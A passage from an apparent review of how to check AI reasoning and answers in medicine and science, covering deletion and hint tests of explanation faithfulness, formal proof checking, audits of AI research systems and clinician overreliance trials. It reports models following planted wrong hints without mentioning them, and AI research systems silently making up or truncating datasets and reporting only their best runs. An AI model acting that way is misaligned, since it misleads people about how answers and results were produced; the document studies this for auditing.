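| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83% | 17–30% | 28% | 30% |
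| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 92% | 8–15% | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | 9–17% | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 96% | 4–8% | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 73% | 27–45% | 28% | 51% |

OpenBioLLM scored 0.28, but at least 27% of its answers would probably have changed even with nothing deleted. Its score is therefore almost no evidence of which concepts it used. For GLM and MiniMax, too, deleting a cited concept changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did. Deletion had a clear effect only in the DeepSeek model, MedGemma and GPT-4o-mini.

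The comparison assumes that the deletion runs were as random as the repeats. Bolla and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for the repeats but do not give one for the deletions. If it was lower, chance would explain less. The paraphrases may also have lost details, especially since a model wrote them.

Random changes raise the average and overlapping evidence lowers it, so 23.3% is better read as the result of one experiment than as an estimate of how much of an explanation is true.

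### Right answers that scored lower than wrong ones

Bolla and colleagues' most surprising result is that right answers scored lower than wrong ones (0.212 versus 0.398). They suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. They also found that the more consistently a model answered a question, the lower its score, and warn that a model may answer consistently because it takes the same shortcut each time.

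Noise is a simpler explanation. Models' answers vary more between runs on questions they find hard, and they get more of those questions wrong. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time when that answer is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. Repeating the questions unchanged would then change at least 5% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. That gap of 25 points is larger than the observed gap of about 19, and it would arise even if the model used its cited evidence equally well in both groups.

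Overlapping evidence could also contribute, but the published figures do not give consistency separately for right and wrong answers, so they cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

A control run could separate noise from other explanations. For every deletion, the researchers would resend the original question at the same settings, along with a version that had an uncited detail of similar length removed. They would then subtract how often answers changed in the controls from how often they changed after deletion, separately for right and wrong answers. If the gap disappeared, noise would be enough to explain it. If it remained, they could delete groups of related findings together to test whether overlapping evidence explained it. The ten repeats that Bolla and colleagues already have would cover part of this work.

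*Compared to What?* (2026) explains how the two controls differ. A researcher can remove randomness by using the same random draws in both runs, but only a comparison edit can show whether the answer changed because of the concept or because of some other difference in the edited text.

A lower temperature can also make answers more consistent, where users can set it. *Instability Floors* (2026) measured how often clinical AI agents changed their answers when the same input was repeated. Setting the temperature to zero stopped the changes in three of four models run locally and prevented most of them in the fourth, but it did not stop them in a model on a hosted service. Taking the majority of five answers removed only 39% of the instability in the study's main model. Users who cannot set the temperature instead have to measure how often the answers change.

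### Planting a hint

Ablation tests the reasons a model gives. Planting a hint in the question can reveal a reason the model leaves out. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the same exam questions, then checked whether the model chose B and whether its explanation mentioned the hint.

| Response to a wrong hint | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
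|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the hinted answer | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

Random variation cannot explain effects of this size, since it would seldom shift so many answers to the same wrong option. The wording matters, though, because a sentence that presents an option as correct is close to an instruction, and a model may follow it without evaluating the medical question. The software searched for set phrases such as "based on the hint", so it could have missed subtler acknowledgements.

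Claude chose the wrong option 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint. A reader who saw the hint in Claude's explanation could at least discount the answer, while GPT-5's explanation would have given a reader no reason to do so.

In both kinds of test, the models wrote their reasons as part of the answer, so the results do not cover any hidden chain of thought.

A model passes a hint test by disclosing one influence that the auditor chose in advance. It may leave out others, and it may treat different hints differently, as Zaman and Srivastava found with the professor and the black squares. Auditors should therefore plant the kind of influence they are worried about, which in a hospital might be a colleague's earlier misdiagnosis in the notes.

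Older results may not carry over to newer models. Earlier researchers reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% by giving them examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. Afolabi and colleagues tried a similar method on the three newer models and found almost no effect.

### When written reasoning lowers accuracy

Auditors need written reasons to test, but asking a model for them can make its answers worse. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Each model did every task twice, once giving only the answer and once reasoning step by step first.

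Written reasoning lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models (86.3%). GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6. Weaker models generally lost more. Ten of the 13 models that improved gained less than a point.

Many of the tasks involved finding or coding information, such as picking out every drug in a note, and long reasoning helps little with that. Some models also failed to give a valid answer after reasoning, which may explain part of the loss. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 complicate the comparison because they may reason even when the prompt asks only for an answer. The results therefore apply to prompts that ask 2025 models to reason, and they don't show that a current model would diagnose better without reasoning.

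The losses grew with the length of the reasoning, in GPT-4o from roughly 5 percentage points for the shortest texts to roughly 15 for the longest. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the trend, even though hard cases produce longer texts, because Wu and colleagues compared both prompts on the same cases.

Reasoning that stayed close to the patient's record did less damage. Wu and colleagues used software to extract the medical concepts in the record, $C_x$, and in the reasoning, $C_r$, and calculated

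$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_r \cup C_x|} \qquad\qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_x|}$$

If a record contains ten concepts and the reasoning mentions eight, six of them from the record, the overlap is $6/12 = 0.5$ and the coverage is $6/10 = 0.6$. Higher values of both were associated with higher scores and smaller losses. This is a correlation, so forcing a model to repeat the record might not help. But low coverage is easy to detect and gives a reviewer a reason to look more closely.

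These losses also bear on the dispute about faithfulness, because they suggest that the written reasoning, or at least the request for it, influences the answer, usually for the worse in these tasks. If the reasoning were purely for show, asking for it should have changed the answers little.

### What rubrics for clinical reasoning measure

Medical schools use rubrics, or marking schemes, to judge how students interpret a case and justify a diagnosis, and researchers now apply similar ones to models. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews the available rubrics and finds that they are reasonably good at assessing how a response summarises the problem and compares possible diagnoses. They are weaker at assessing how it handles uncertainty and records in which a later entry overrides an earlier one.

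A good rubric can help reviewers find omissions that are easy to miss in a fluent explanation. In one study in the review, doctors wrote weighted criteria for five difficult scenarios. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those essential for safety. An unweighted average would have hidden much of that difference.

Marking reasoning by hand is slow, so researchers often use another model as the judge. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 hard medical questions for which experts had written out the correct reasoning.

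| | Experts | AI judge with the experts' reasoning | AI judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of scores for twelve models | 0.45–0.76 | 0.48–0.77 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Correlation with the experts' scores | | 0.68–0.87 | 0.01–0.27 |

Without the reference answer, the judge gave every model a high mark and barely distinguished good reasoning from bad. When it had the reference, its marks were close to the experts', and grading took 52 minutes instead of about 62 hours. A hospital can therefore use this method to compare models on old cases, but not to check a model's explanation for a new patient, because new cases have no reference answer.

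High agreement between judges can also arise by chance. Two judges who each passed 90% of items at random would agree on 82% of them. Jiang and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report agreement after correcting for chance.

No rubric can show from the text alone whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer. The newborn's facial abnormalities are textbook signs of DiGeorge syndrome, so an examiner would rightly give GPT-4o-mini credit for citing them, although deleting them did not change its answer. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) has raters score seven areas from 1 to 5, including accuracy, reasoning and safety. It states that the scores apply to the response and not to the process behind it. Nobody has yet tested whether different raters using the rubric would give similar scores.

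### A procedure for an auditor

The full procedure takes about 100 runs for a case with five cited facts. A hospital could apply it to a sample of past cases before adopting a model and again after each update. For a single patient, a doctor could run the case a few times, then run it again without the finding that seems to decide the answer.

1. Save the original case, answer and reasons. Mark each reason as a fact in the case, general medical knowledge or the model's own inference. Only facts in the case are suitable for deletion.
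2. Run the unchanged case ten times, each in a new conversation with the same settings, and count how often the usual answer appears. If the answers vary widely, record that the model has no stable answer and stop, because deletions will reveal little.
3. Delete one cited fact wherever it appears, including in other words, and run the edited case ten times. Do the same for each of the other facts. If the usual answer falls from nine runs in ten to three, chance alone would produce so large a difference only about 2% of the time. A fall from nine to seven means very little.
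4. Delete an uncited detail of similar length and run that version ten times. If it changes the answer as often as the cited facts did, the edits themselves may be responsible.
5. Delete all the facts that support the same conclusion and run the case again. If the answer changes only now, the model probably used some of them as substitutes for one another.
6. Restore the case and add a false suggestion of a kind that occurs in practice. Count how often the answer follows it and how often the explanation says so.
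7. Reword the original case in several ways, have a clinician confirm that every detail survived, and compare the answers with those from the plain repeats.
8. Run the case without asking for reasons. If the usual answer is different, asking for an explanation may have changed the result, and someone has to check both answers against the evidence.
9. Record the counts and claim no more than they support. "Deleting the X-ray finding reduced pneumonia from nine answers in ten to three" is a result. "The model diagnosed pneumonia because of the X-ray" goes further, since other evidence may have mattered too.

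## Checking the answer without relying on the reasoning

Even a thorough audit of a model's stated reasons may not show why the model gave its answer. A doctor or scientist could instead check whether the answer is right. In a long-running debate about AI in medicine, one side holds that whether an answer is right matters more than why the model gave it.

### The case for testing over explaining

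Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors had good evidence that both drugs worked, and patients benefited from them.

Convincing explanations have hurt people. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed the theory was false. Researchers had reasons to expect beta-carotene and retinol to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial of the supplements early because people taking them developed the disease more often than people who weren't.

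Doctors' judgement is also opaque. A doctor can explain a decision afterwards, but the reasons she gives may not be what produced it. A hospital can measure a model's error rate by running it on 10,000 old cases, but it can't test a doctor that way. If one model misses five of every 100 cancers and another, which is easier to understand, misses eight, choosing the second would leave three more of every 100 patients with cancer undiagnosed.

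Explanations can also distort how people use a model. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* warns that readers tend to take explanations as statements about causes. A doctor may then trust a bad answer because the explanation fits her beliefs, or reject a good one because it doesn't. The paper argues that trust should rest on validation and on studies of whether the model improves decisions. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) examined the claim that explainable AI would win the trust of health workers and make its decisions transparent, and judged that the methods of the time did not justify that hope.

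### Why average accuracy is not enough

This argument holds only if someone has done the testing. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine learning studies in leading medical informatics journals include external validation, which tests a model on data from outside the setting where it was developed.

The comparison with aspirin is also weaker for language models. Aspirin is always the same molecule, and doctors know which uses trials have tested, whereas a provider can change a language model and users can ask it anything. A good score on one set of cases therefore covers few of the questions a hospital will ask it.

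The best-known reply is that a program's accuracy rates don't show whether its answer is right for an individual patient. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its sensitivity is 95%, so it flags 95% of patients who have pneumonia, and its specificity is 90%, so it clears 90% of those who don't. When it flags someone, the doctor cannot tell from these figures whether that patient has pneumonia.

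They can give her a probability, though, if she knows the share $\pi$ of similar patients who have pneumonia:

$$P(\text{pneumonia} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + 0.10\,(1-\pi)}$$

The result is about 90% if half of these patients have pneumonia and 51% if a tenth do. Toma and Yusupov accept that models can estimate such probabilities, but object that a diagnosis often demands certainty. Doctors seldom have certainty either. The more serious problem is that 95% is an average, so the program may still work badly for a particular group of patients. Toma and Yusupov mention that X-ray programs trained on patients of mixed ages can fail completely on children's wrists.

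Explanations can help find such failures. In a well-known case, a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives but rated patients with asthma as low risk. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, which kept many of them alive. The network's predictions were accurate under existing care, so measuring their accuracy did not reveal the problem. A hospital that used the network to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered patients with asthma.

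Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue more generally that clinical validation alone cannot prevent a loss of control. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, people should use explanations to audit AI systems and catch their flaws and biases. It makes sense for developers and auditors to use explanations to look for weaknesses in a model, while anyone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs evidence that the answer is right. Apart from any legal duty to explain a decision, how much explanation a user needs then depends on how good that evidence is.

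### Computer-checked proof

The strongest evidence comes from formal proof. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions and axioms. The author's reasons for taking a step do not affect the result.

Such checks can find errors that human readers have missed. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company used dozens of AI agents to write a 43.1-million-line Lean version of the proof in 24 days.

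The work exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing hypotheses, but 34 were noteworthy departures from the published record that Axiom had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they proved it by a different route.

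Lean guarantees only the formal statement, which may differ from the one its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives this example:

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \geq 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

The statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Anyone who tried to prove it would fail and probably notice the mistake.

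A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous because the proof can still succeed. Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families. The blog's author has met nobody who claims to have checked these definitions carefully, and thinks the proof by Axiom's system is the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that the list of groups leaves nothing out, since an incomplete list would make the theorem false, but it is much weaker evidence that the list contains nothing extra. If one definition were too broad, "every finite simple group is on this list" would still be true, but mathematicians would learn less from it.

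A paper's Lean code sometimes does not cover its main result. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of the mathematical papers it published in October 2026. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them does not state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

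A Lean proof of the right theorem can also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that an AI system can change an argument while translating it into Lean, as long as Lean accepts the result. They found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written proof. They also show that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This does not prevent an expert from comparing a single statement with its translation.

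In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) compared Anthropic's Lean proof with the papers it drew on, with the help of AI agents. The final statement was the right one, but some intermediate results were narrower than those in the papers or used different definitions. None of the differences established an error. Readers who need only the theorem can therefore use it with confidence, but anyone reusing an intermediate result should check exactly what the Lean version proves.

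Finally, running the check can require a powerful computer. The Xena post describes a 13-million-line proof from Anthropic that its author could not compile until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false proof, and it may have others.

### Repeating the analysis and testing the prediction

Most scientific claims are about the world and have no formal proof, but many depend on code that someone can rerun. If the rerun produces the same numbers, they did come from that code and data. The numbers may still be wrong, because a program with the wrong formula gives the same wrong number every time. A second scientist who writes a new analysis of the same data is more likely to find such a mistake.

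Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had scientists check 102 statements from three reports by an AI research system of the same name. The scientists did not see the code or papers behind the statements. In an average run, Kosmos executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Basis of the statement | Upheld | Share |
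|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The interpretations were the least accurate, and they are usually what a reader wants from a report. With only 19 of them, their true accuracy could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. The developers also chose the three reports. Even the overall rate of 79.4% is low for a long argument. If a conclusion depends on five independent statements, each with that chance of being right, all five will be right only about 32% of the time.

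*When AI Does Science* (2025), an outside evaluation of Kosmos in radiation biology, tried to refute three of Kosmos's hypotheses. One, which identified the gene CDO1 as a regulator, remained significant under statistical testing, and the other two failed. The researchers also found that many sets of genes performed about as well as a 12-gene signature from Kosmos, so there was little special about those 12 genes. Rerunning the original analysis would not have shown this, because it would only have reproduced the signature's score.

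A laboratory experiment can test a prediction against new evidence, as when the battery chemists measured their leading compound and found that its reversibility was poor. The result is less definite than a Lean check because experiments vary and sometimes fail for unrelated reasons. A successful experiment also doesn't confirm the explanation, since a compound can work for a reason that neither the model nor the chemist had in mind. But checking on paper cannot replace an experiment. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although their developers had some reason to expect them to work.

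### Tracing claims to their sources

When nobody can repeat the work, a reader can at least look up each source and check separately whether it exists, whether its details are correct, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is relevant.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references that models from mid-2025 had suggested and a human expert had not found. The models had invented few of them, but many had details that did not match the real publication. ChatGPT Deep Research did best. It invented no references, and 78% of those it suggested were perfect. The researchers also judged 84 of the papers suggested by the older ChatGPT-4o irrelevant.

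Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose a clinical system with built-in source checking. It would first resolve ambiguous terms, such as "MS", which can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. It would then search a curated collection in which every item carries its date, version and strength of evidence. The model could use only what the search found and would have to link each claim to a source. A tamper-evident log would record every step, including changes to the collection, so an auditor could later see which guideline was in force when the system gave its advice.

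Alu and Oluwadare built no prototype of the framework and ran no experiments, so nobody knows whether it would reduce errors. They list citation accuracy as one of the unsolved problems. Kosmos, for example, links every statement to code or a paper, yet the scientists did not uphold about a fifth of the statements they checked. Its weakest statements combined several findings, and a reader could confirm each finding separately without noticing that the combination was wrong.

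Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, measured how often a research system's accepted claims did not match the sources, code or experiments behind them. When they audited their own system in three subjects, the mismatch rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, or about one claim in six. Three other systems did worse in every comparison.

### Whether code and logs help to find faults

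Some faults cannot be detected from the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two systems that run machine learning experiments and write papers about them. The researchers invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes so that the answers could not have been in the systems' training data.

Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes made up a dataset or used only part of the one provided without saying so in the paper. Both also tended to report the experiments that did best on the final test, even when earlier results were weak. This resembles running a study many times and publishing the best outcome.

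Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for faults. Using only the paper, it correctly judged whether a fault was present 51% of the time, close to chance. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. They recommend that journals require both the logs and the code. The experiment did not measure how much the same material would help human reviewers, who have less time to read it.

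Logs help less when the important evidence is hard to find. Queen and colleagues planted false claims in research reports and gave AI auditors the records of the system that produced each report. One record, from a general coding agent, was an unsorted folder of logs, code, data and figures. The altered report omitted a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. All three auditors missed the omission. A laboratory that keeps records for an audit should therefore link each claim to the exact file and result that support it.

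### When the reference answer is wrong

Checking against known answers works only if those answers are right. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that was easy to compare and hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, but its score was lower at first. When the physicists re-examined several answers they had marked wrong, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these errors, Astra's answer proved right in each of these cases.

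The problem is widespread in older tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists investigated 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol and similar cases in six physics benchmarks.

| Where the fault lay | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The question or the reference answer | 194 | 63% |
| The grading | 95 | 31% |
| The model | 19 | 6% |

In one grading error, the reference answer for the tension in a rope was $\sqrt{6}P/18$ and the model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$. The two are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit. After the physicists repaired or removed faulty questions and corrected the grading, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one benchmark rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The two scores cover different sets of questions, so not all of the rise is a correction. For four of the six benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions the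 model had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed any wrong answer that matched a wrong reference.

Faulty references matter more as models improve. Let $m$ be the chance that the model is wrong and $r$ the chance that the reference is wrong. If the two make independent errors and never give the same wrong answer, the model is right in this share of disagreements:

$$\frac{r(1-m)}{m + r - mr}$$

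Suppose 10% of the reference answers are wrong. A model that is wrong half the time will be right in about 9% of its disagreements with the reference, so an examiner can reasonably side with the reference. A model that is wrong 2% of the time will be right in about 83% of its disagreements, so the examiner should rework the reference answer before marking the model down.

Automated checkers raise the same difficulty. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), researchers read 20 of an AI auditor's objections to scientific code that had passed its tests. Some objections pointed to real differences between the code and its instructions, while others stemmed from contradictions in the benchmark or from tests too weak to tell outputs apart. Some objections that looked like false alarms may therefore have been justified. Liu, Liu and Wright found similar problems with the medical licensing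 questions that o1 had supposedly failed.

### Why a diagnosis is harder to check

A physicist can rework a calculation as often as necessary, but a doctor who doubts a diagnosis may have to order a scan that uses radiation or a biopsy that can cause bleeding. Waiting for the result may also harm the patient. Asking the model again is easy, but agreement across repeated runs is weak evidence because the model can repeat the same mistake.

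Outcomes are a poor substitute for a test because they come late and because they reflect the treatment as well as the disease, as the pneumonia patients with asthma showed. Hospitals also tend to test the patients they are already worried about. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and a model flags 80 of them. If the hospital tests only those 80, it will confirm every case and have no record of the 20 the model missed.

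Doctors therefore can't check everything, and have to compare the cost of a check with the cost of an error. In this invented example, a model reads a patient's notes and concludes that there is no pneumonia. The doctor can accept this or order an X-ray with the 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity that Toma and Yusupov used. The X-ray costs 1 unit, counting money, radiation and delay. Treating a healthy patient by mistake costs 5 units, and missing pneumonia costs 100. If $p$ is the chance that the model has missed a case, the expected costs are

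$$\text{no X-ray} = 100p$$

$$\text{X-ray} = 1 + 100(0.05)p + 5(0.10)(1-p) = 1.5 + 4.5p$$

The X-ray is worthwhile when $p$ exceeds $1.5/95.5$, or about 1.6%. If it cost 3 units, perhaps because the patient had to travel, the threshold would be about 3.7%. If rerunning a calculation costs 0.01 units and catches every error, a scientist should do it whenever the chance of an equally serious error exceeds one in 10,000.

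Now suppose validation shows that the model is wrong about 1% of the patients it clears. Based on that figure, the doctor would order no X-rays. But a tenth of these patients have weakened immune systems, and the model is wrong about 4% of them and 0.67% of the others.

| Policy | Expected cost per 100 patients |
|---|---|
| X-ray nobody | 100 |
| X-ray everybody | 155 |
| X-ray only patients with weakened immune systems | 77 |

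The average was accurate but led to a worse policy. To do better, the doctor needed the error rate for patients like hers, which more detailed validation could supply without explaining the model's reasoning. She would also have to interpret the X-ray with care, because among patients with weakened immune systems whom the model had cleared, only about 28% of positive X-rays would be true cases.

For rare kinds of patient, even detailed validation may not show whether the model's error rate is low enough. If the hospital has tested the model on only 20 such patients and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. That is well above the threshold, so the doctor should order the X-ray.

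## How well human reviewers catch the model's errors

For most answers, the only check is a person who reads what the model wrote and decides whether to act on it, without ordering an X-ray or rerunning a calculation. That person can accept a wrong answer (overreliance) or reject a right one (underreliance).

### Trials of doctors working with a model

An early randomised trial found that access to a model made little difference to how well doctors worked through written cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to complete up to six cases. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 awarded points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

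The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, an estimated 16 points above the doctors without it. The solo runs had an advantage because the researchers refined the prompt, while the doctors wrote their own. Five of the 25 doctors with access to GPT-4 had never used such a tool before.

Later trials have been more favourable. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 clinicians, most of them French kidney specialists, to diagnose up to ten difficult cases each. Clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of answers without AI and 57.5% after seeing GPT-5's suggestions. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. The group without AI had no other reference sources, which may be one reason the gain was larger than in the 2024 trial.

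Clinicians in the AI group also answered once before they saw the suggestion, and only 25.4% of those first answers were right, compared with 37.2% in the other group. The AI group may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. If so, the rise from 25.4% to 57.5% overstates how much the suggestions helped, and comparing the two groups gives a fairer estimate.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a setting closer to an ordinary appointment. Thirteen Spanish family doctors talked to virtual patients in 260 consultations. In 140 of these, an assistant built on GPT-4o used the live conversation to update an on-screen list of possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The cases were deliberately hard, and the doctors could not order scans or laboratory tests.

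After adjustment, the doctors' three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

The assistant appeared to add 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases and subtract 7.7 in the easiest, but these figures probably exaggerate the contrast. The researchers classed a case as hard if unassisted doctors had got it wrong, and each case had only about three unassisted consultations. If two doctors happened to miss a case, it would count as hard, and the assisted doctors would look better by comparison.

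### Errors in 1,000 consultations

Cusacovich and colleagues also ran the assistant, hidden from the doctor, in the 120 unassisted consultations, so they knew what it would have suggested. Their published counts show roughly how often the doctor's first diagnosis was right.

| Assistant's main suggestion | Doctor right, suggestion shown | Doctor right, suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
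| Wrong | At most 6 of 51 (12%) | At most 14 of 47 (30%) |

The bottom row is the total number of right first diagnoses, 79 and 61, minus those that matched a right suggestion. On these small counts, the assistant raised the doctors' accuracy by about 18 points when it was right and lowered it by about as much when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose overall because the assistant was right more often than wrong.

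The same rates give the following picture for 1,000 assisted consultations.

| Suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis | Consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The suggested one | 521 |
| Right | Another one | 114 |
| Wrong | The suggested one | 207 |
| Wrong | A different wrong one | At least 114 |
| Wrong | The right one | At most 43 |

Doctors did not catch 207 of the assistant's 364 errors, but the assistant did not cause all of those mistakes. When the wrong suggestion was hidden, doctors still made the same mistake in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%). At that rate across all 364 cases, they would have made about 147 of the 207 errors anyway, which leaves about 60 that the assistant may have caused. The uncertainty is wide, with the researchers' adjusted interval running from about 10 fewer errors per 1,000 to 134 more.

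Total errors still fell, from 492 wrong first diagnoses per 1,000 without the assistant to 436 with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. A routine clinic would see easier cases. If the assistant were wrong in 5% of them and doctors followed it as often as in the study, they would miss about 28 of its errors per 1,000 cases. That number could approach 50 if doctors stopped checking a tool that was nearly always right.

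### Advice with planted errors

Researchers can measure overreliance more directly by putting known errors into the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. One group got recommendations without errors, and the other got some with serious mistakes inserted. The mean score was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

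About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the flawed advice affected only them, their average loss was about 20 points ($14.0/0.7$). All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which evidently did not fully protect them. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

A wrong rating attributed to an AI can mislead radiologists even without fluent text, though experience offers some protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among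 very experienced ones.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026, *PLOS Digital Health*) tested whether doctors notice that an AI's advice is wrong when their patients' outcomes contradict it. The 223 participants, recruited online, said they were physicians. Each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but both groups actually responded identically. After each decision, the participant learned whether the patient had recovered.

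| | Effective drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug, without it | 70%, 20% | 70%, 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness in "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness in "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

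When the drug was effective, the participants' own choices made the labels look right. They withheld the drug from many "less sensitive" patients, so only about 48% of those patients would have recovered, compared with about 65% of the others. To notice that the labels were wrong, a participant had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

That does not explain the results with the useless drug, where 70% of patients recovered regardless of label or treatment. Participants still believed the drug worked and that it worked better in the patients the AI had picked.

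Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deference may have been reasonable. The disease was invented, so nobody could have prior knowledge of it, and doctors learn to follow established classifications. This is a better defence of the early decisions than of the final ratings, which participants gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

The effect may not be specific to AI either. The same researchers had earlier found it among members of the public, in a study that did not present the labels as AI-generated. A hospital should therefore not expect doctors to discover a faulty classification from their own cases. Someone has to compare the outcomes of similar patients who received the same treatment.

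### Rejecting right advice

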